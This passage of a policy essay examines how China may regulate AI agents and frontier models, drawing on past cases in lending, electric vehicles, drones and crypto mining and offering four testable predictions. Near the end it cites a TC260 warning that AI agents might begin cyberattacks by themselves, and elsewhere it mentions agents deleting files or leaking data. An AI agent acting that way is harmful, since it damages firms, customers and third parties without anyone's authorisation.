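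Local governments may know more about this stage than CAC does. A district that refunds part of a computing bill sees the contract, the invoice and the proof of delivery. Longgang's officials could therefore learn about an unusually large computing rental months before the company applied to register anything. Requiring subsidised firms to report large training runs and serious test incidents to CAC would cost the district almost nothing. The requirement would miss companies that never claim a subsidy, and a company with something to hide could decline the money.

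## What the past cases predict for frontier AI

China closed its peer-to-peer lending industry, kept its electric vehicle industry growing but attached conditions, and opened its airspace to drones in stages. The table compares these three cases with AI agents.

| | Peer-to-peer lending | Electric vehicles | Drones | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls entry | In practice nobody; provincial registration never worked | Industry ministry, through vehicle approval and the subsidy catalogue | Air traffic authorities and the civil aviation regulator | CAC for public AI services, MIIT for phones; nobody for software a firm installs itself |
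| Who bears losses | Savers in every province | The central treasury for false claims; drivers for unsafe cars | People under the route, and the operator | The firm that uses the agent, and its customers anywhere |
| How soon harm shows | After months or years, when new deposits stop | At once for crashes; after years for false claims | At once | At once for deleted files; perhaps never for a quiet leak |
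| How many firms | About 5,000 platforms at the peak | About 200 manufacturers in 2024 | Over 1,500 companies in Shenzhen alone, but few delivery operators | 1,245 registered AI services; an unknown number of firms using agents |
| Safety conditions on subsidies | None found | Yes, through the catalogue | Yes, through certificates and approved routes | Rare; Wuxi's draft was the main exception |
| From central promotion to binding rule | About three years (2013 to 2016) | No gap; requirements came with the first subsidies | No gap; airspace controls came first | 15 months so far without a general rule; under 8 months for AI companions |
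| Outcome | Closure | Growth under conditions | Access in stages | Undecided |

In the two industries that survived, a central body could reject a company or product before it reached the public, and local subsidies depended on that decision. Peer-to-peer lending had no such check. By 2018 the central government could no longer separate the sound platforms from the frauds, so it closed them all.

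Electric vehicle subsidies also attracted a lot of fraud, but the finance ministry could punish individual bus makers, raise the next year's requirements and keep paying everyone else. The authorities could open areas to drones one at a time and reverse a decision in one place. The city of Beijing banned drone sales in 2026 without stopping drone deliveries in Shenzhen.

An agent that a firm installs on its own computers resembles peer-to-peer lending in the first two rows, because nobody checks it beforehand and much of the harm falls on people elsewhere. A frontier model is closer to an electric car, because few companies can build one and CAC tests it before the public can use it, though the developer's staff use it before that test.

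### Four accounts of Chinese regulation

The most pessimistic account comes from the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who told Hendrix (2024), in *How China Regulates Tech*, that Chinese regulators do either very little or too much. Agencies answer to the top leadership, so they leave an industry alone while the leaders favour it. Bad news gets lost or distorted on its way up. When the leaders finally signal a change, agencies rush to show their loyalty and go too far.

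Zhang's main example is the campaign against internet companies that began in late 2020. Regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before the sale was due to launch. On Christmas Eve the antitrust regulator announced in a single sentence that it was investigating Alibaba, whose shares fell more than 13% the next trading day. When the regulator fined Alibaba US$2.8 billion four months later, the shares rose 7% because investors had feared worse. The campaign lasted about 18 months.

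Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, places AI in the lax phase of this cycle. The government invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it is reluctant to regulate them strictly. American limits on chip exports make it more reluctant, and AI's harms had not yet threatened social stability when Zhang wrote. If Zhang is right, enforcement will stay light until a crisis, and the response will then hurt sound companies along with bad ones.

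The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann described a more orderly process, "experimentation under hierarchy", in which local governments experiment and the centre turns the lessons into national policy. Tsai and Lin, in *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"*, add that under Xi Jinping a central document first authorises local governments to experiment, and they then report back. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* finds that pressure from above has made experimenting obligatory. On this account, AI Plus was the authorisation, Longgang and Wuxi were trials, and later national rules should borrow whatever worked. The experiments Heilmann studied did best where officials could gain from helping new businesses. They mostly failed to provide social goods, which need public scrutiny and strict central enforcement. Computer security more closely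 resembles those goods.

Other scholars stress divided authority. Until 2018 three central agencies shared antitrust enforcement, and rivalries continued inside the single regulator that replaced them. If AI policy works the same way, CAC, MIIT and the NDRC should produce overlapping rules, and a comprehensive AI law should stall. The law has been slow, but the three agencies issued the May 2026 opinions together. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, one group on AI safety standards has vice-chairs from CNCERT, an industry-ministry institute and a police research institute. That could mean the agencies cooperate, or that none of them would let another write the standards alone.

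The last account treats local promotion and central warnings as a division of labour, in which districts speed up adoption and central bodies limit the damage. CFR credits China with "a coordinated regulatory apparatus". China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* more cautiously describes a central government that appeared to tacitly allow local experiments while worrying about cybersecurity. If the two sides were coordinating in March, they did it badly, since Longgang ignored the industry ministry's first warning in its draft.

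As long as nothing goes badly wrong, all four accounts broadly predict local money, central advice and few penalties. They differ on what would follow a serious accident. Zhang's account predicts a sweeping campaign, while Heilmann's predicts revised pilots. The divided-authority account predicts that several agencies would issue separate rules, and the division-of-labour account predicts that the promotion policy would continue with added security conditions.

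AI's own history only partly supports Zhang. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls 2017 to early 2020 the "Go-Go Era", with ambitious goals and minimal regulation. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI followed between 2021 and 2023. Zhang found that the licensing of generative AI began to ease in late 2023. This cycle of loosening and tightening was mild, and the government never closed the industry.

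### Cryptocurrency mining

The 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining tests whether the comparison holds outside the industries that suggested it. Miners run specialised computers around the clock to process transactions in return for new coins. The central government banned cryptocurrency exchanges in 2017, according to Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021), but some provinces still offered miners cheap power and tax breaks. Sichuan, which has more hydropower in the rainy season than it can use, decided in July 2019 to set up zones for energy-intensive industries.

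Caixin's *The Fall of China's Last Bitcoin Mining Haven* (2021) follows a miner it calls Liu Weimin. Liu started in 2016 with ten machines in a startup incubator that paid the whole electricity bill, and made nearly 200 yuan a day. After he added 50 more machines, the incubator evicted the operation because of the electricity bills. Within a few years Liu owned more than ten mining farms in Sichuan and was a frequent guest at government events. Districts that offer free computing for AI agents could attract customers like Liu.

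On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining and trading. Four weeks later Sichuan ordered 26 projects to close, including one with 80,000 machines. China's share of the computing power behind Bitcoin fell from 75% in September 2019 to 34.3% in June 2021 and zero in July, according to fDi Intelligence.

The outcome fits the table, since no central body decided who could start mining and the industry ended in closure. The path to closure fits less well, because no collapse on the scale of Ezubao's preceded the ban. The committee cited financial risk, and Inner Mongolia had already decided in March to shut its mines to meet energy targets, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). Sichuan's order also closed mines that ran on hydropower the province would otherwise have wasted, which is the overshooting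 Zhang describes.

Fortune (2021) reported that earlier attempts to restrain mining had failed at the local level. This time, Inner Mongolia planned to discipline officials who helped miners, and in September the NDRC made the ban on new projects a criterion for assessing governments' energy-saving performance, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). In the earlier model, both steps raised k, the local government's share of the loss. They did not work everywhere. Inner Mongolia later seized 10,100 illegal machines from a warehouse in a government-run innovation park, according to Forkast.

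The NDRC's notice ranks below a departmental measure, yet Chinese courts have since refused to recognise mining contracts. The 2026 opinions on agents could gain force in the same way if a judge used them to decide whether a company had been careless.

The table omits how much the central government wants the industry, which the mining case also brings out. The NDRC's notice described mining as contributing little to the economy. No central document describes AI that way, so a ban on AI as complete as the one on mining is much less likely.

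### Local promotion without a crackdown

Made in China 2025, the national plan to upgrade manufacturing, turned out differently. Local governments initiated most of the policy experiments under the plan, according to the Tokyo Foundation. There is no known central campaign to shut down the industries it promoted.

One likely reason is that the harm from a subsidised factory robot mostly stays with the buyer. If the robot breaks down, the factory loses output, but people elsewhere don't lose their savings. The central government has reason to object to waste, but little reason to ban the robots. Beijing has not visibly objected to Longgang's robot vouchers, for example. By the same reasoning, regulators will probably leave alone an agent that runs on an isolated machine without customer data.

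This is a weak test. Electric vehicles were among the plan's target industries, so it partly repeats a case already in the table. The plan is also so broad that "no crackdown" holds for it as a whole but not for every part.

### Too few cases

Six features, even with only two possible values each, allow 64 combinations, and the table contains three finished cases. Other explanations fit those cases just as well. Peer-to-peer lending and cryptocurrency both involved household money and financial risk, while cars and drones are hardware that China exports. Perhaps the central government closes troublesome financial businesses and keeps manufacturers, and control over entry mattered little. Frontier AI is neither finance nor hardware, so that rule would not predict what happens to it.

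The cases are also famous ones, because researchers write about industries that collapse or dominate world markets. The comparison includes only industries where local promotion met central control, so it cannot show how often promotion leads to control. Drawing a random sample of local promotions from the industrial policy documents that Fang and colleagues collected, and counting how many later met a central ban, would give a much better estimate.

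The forecasts below are therefore informed guesses.

### Four predictions

**Local subsidies will start to carry safety conditions.** Longgang already asks for registration or a third-party test when a firm claims money for model services. Districts will probably extend this to agents once there is a nationally recognised test. The change would show up in the payment guides, which list the documents an applicant must supply. The prediction is wrong if most districts still pay on invoices alone a year after nationally recognised certificates become available. The conditions would have little effect on frontier laboratories, because local money covers so little of their costs.

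**Bans will come sector by sector before any general ban.** The central government restricted cryptocurrency exchanges four years before mining. Restrictions on agents began with state bodies, in the March notices on OpenClaw. Banks, hospitals and power companies are most likely to be next, because the May opinions give their regulators a say over which uses to permit. A published list of permitted uses from a financial or health regulator would be good evidence for this prediction, while an economy-wide suspension of office agents before any such list would be evidence against it.

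The rule on AI companions is already a partial exception, because CAC and its partners defined its scope by what the product does rather than by sector.

**A binding rule on agents will follow a visible incident.** Zhang Linghan argues in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026) that Chinese regulators have stepped in when AI applications began to cause tangible social concern. In earlier cases, the gap between incident and rule was fairly short.

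| Event | Next step | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Police investigate Ezubao, December 2015 | Binding measures on lending platforms, August 2016 | 8 months |
| Finance minister raises bus fraud, January 2016 | Mileage condition for subsidies, 2017 | About a year |
| ChatGPT launches, November 2022 | Binding measures on generative AI take effect, August 2023 | 9 months |
| Xiaomi crash, March 2025 | Draft compulsory standard on driver assistance, September 2025 | 6 months, draft only |
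| OpenClaw craze, March 2026 | No binding rule on office agents by early December | 9 months so far |

Angela Zhang considers the fear of losing control over public discourse the main driver of Chinese AI regulation, and ChatGPT affected what the public reads, though it caused no disaster in China. OpenClaw endangered passwords and customer records, but nobody has yet identified a large group of victims. If an agent harmed thousands of identifiable people at once, a draft binding rule would probably appear within a year. It would most likely be a departmental measure, which is quick to write and amend. Lu Xu, the Lancaster legal specialist, told Domino Theory that such a measure is "just a rule. We can change it." In the same article, Qiheng Chen of the Asia Society did not expect a national AI law in the next few years.

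If regulators issued nothing in the year after such an incident, that would count against the prediction. A binding general rule issued without an incident would also count against it, and would fit Heilmann's account better. The rule on AI companions came close to this second case. A University of Cologne blog describes users whose relationships with AI partners lasted months or years. Chinese regulators acted on that gradual dependence, and no single accident is known to have prompted them.

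**The number of providers will shrink.** This is the least certain of the four predictions. Tighter rules drove out many small lending platforms, and the law firm Reed Smith already warns that offering agent services to outside customers carries significant legal risk. Rules can also lead companies to drop products that earn little. In *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026), one commentator says that ByteDance and Alibaba may have wanted to spend less on a feature with limited commercial prospects, as well as comply with the companion rule. Large companies are also helping to set the industry's terms through November's voluntary pact on agents, which covers how different developers' systems work together, according to *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

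But carmakers multiplied despite strict rules, partly because cities kept weak ones alive. Chen says regulators also scrutinize big AI companies more strictly than startups. A fall in the total number of services registered with CAC, or a run of mergers among model developers, would support the prediction. So far the evidence is against it, since CAC registered 133 services in September and October alone. The cost of training frontier models will probably drive out more competitors than any regulator will.

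China seems unlikely to shut down its whole frontier AI industry as it did peer-to-peer lending. An order for every laboratory to stop training or releasing models would refute this prediction and support Angela Zhang's account.

### Where the comparison fails

In the older cases, the central government could react late and still prevent further harm. Police recovered only about a tenth of what lending platforms owed, but once the platforms closed they took no more deposits. Some failures of frontier AI could spread faster than any agency can draft a rule. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that people can now launch complex cyberattacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and that agents might begin attacks by themselves, causing large incidents without warning. A binding rule issued eight months later would not help the victims. Angela Zhang similarly worries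 that by the time the leadership sees the full harm, it could be too late to reverse it.

Closing an industry also works poorly once a developer has published a model's weights. After the central government announced its crackdown on mining, Liu sent staff to scout sites in North America and Kazakhstan, and a machine shipped abroad no longer used Chinese electricity. But a model copied abroad also keeps running in China. A check is therefore most useful before release, and the registration rules do not require one for weights alone. Much of the harm from a released model might also fall on other countries. Beijing would then bear only part of the loss, like a district that subsidises an agent.

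Because China is competing with the United States, a pause in frontier AI training would do it more strategic harm than any earlier closure. China gave up little of strategic value when it ended peer-to-peer lending or Bitcoin mining, but a laboratory that stopped training for six months could fall behind American competitors, and every official who proposed the pause would have to answer for that. Angela Zhang told Hendrix that the crackdown on internet companies probably widened the gap with American technology firms, although the government may have intended the crackdown to push companies towards more advanced technology. Competition with the United States could also make officials slower to act after a first AI accident than they were with lending.

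Frontier AI is easier to control than peer-to-peer lending in one respect, because the leading laboratories are few, well known and concentrated in a handful of cities, whereas regulators had to find and inspect thousands of lending platforms. CAC could ask each laboratory for its test results in a week, or tell one to delay a model, without issuing any rule, and outsiders might never learn of it. A year without binding rules on frontier models would therefore be weaker evidence of a hands-off policy than such a year was for peer-to-peer lending, and the signs listed above would not cover everything the government does.
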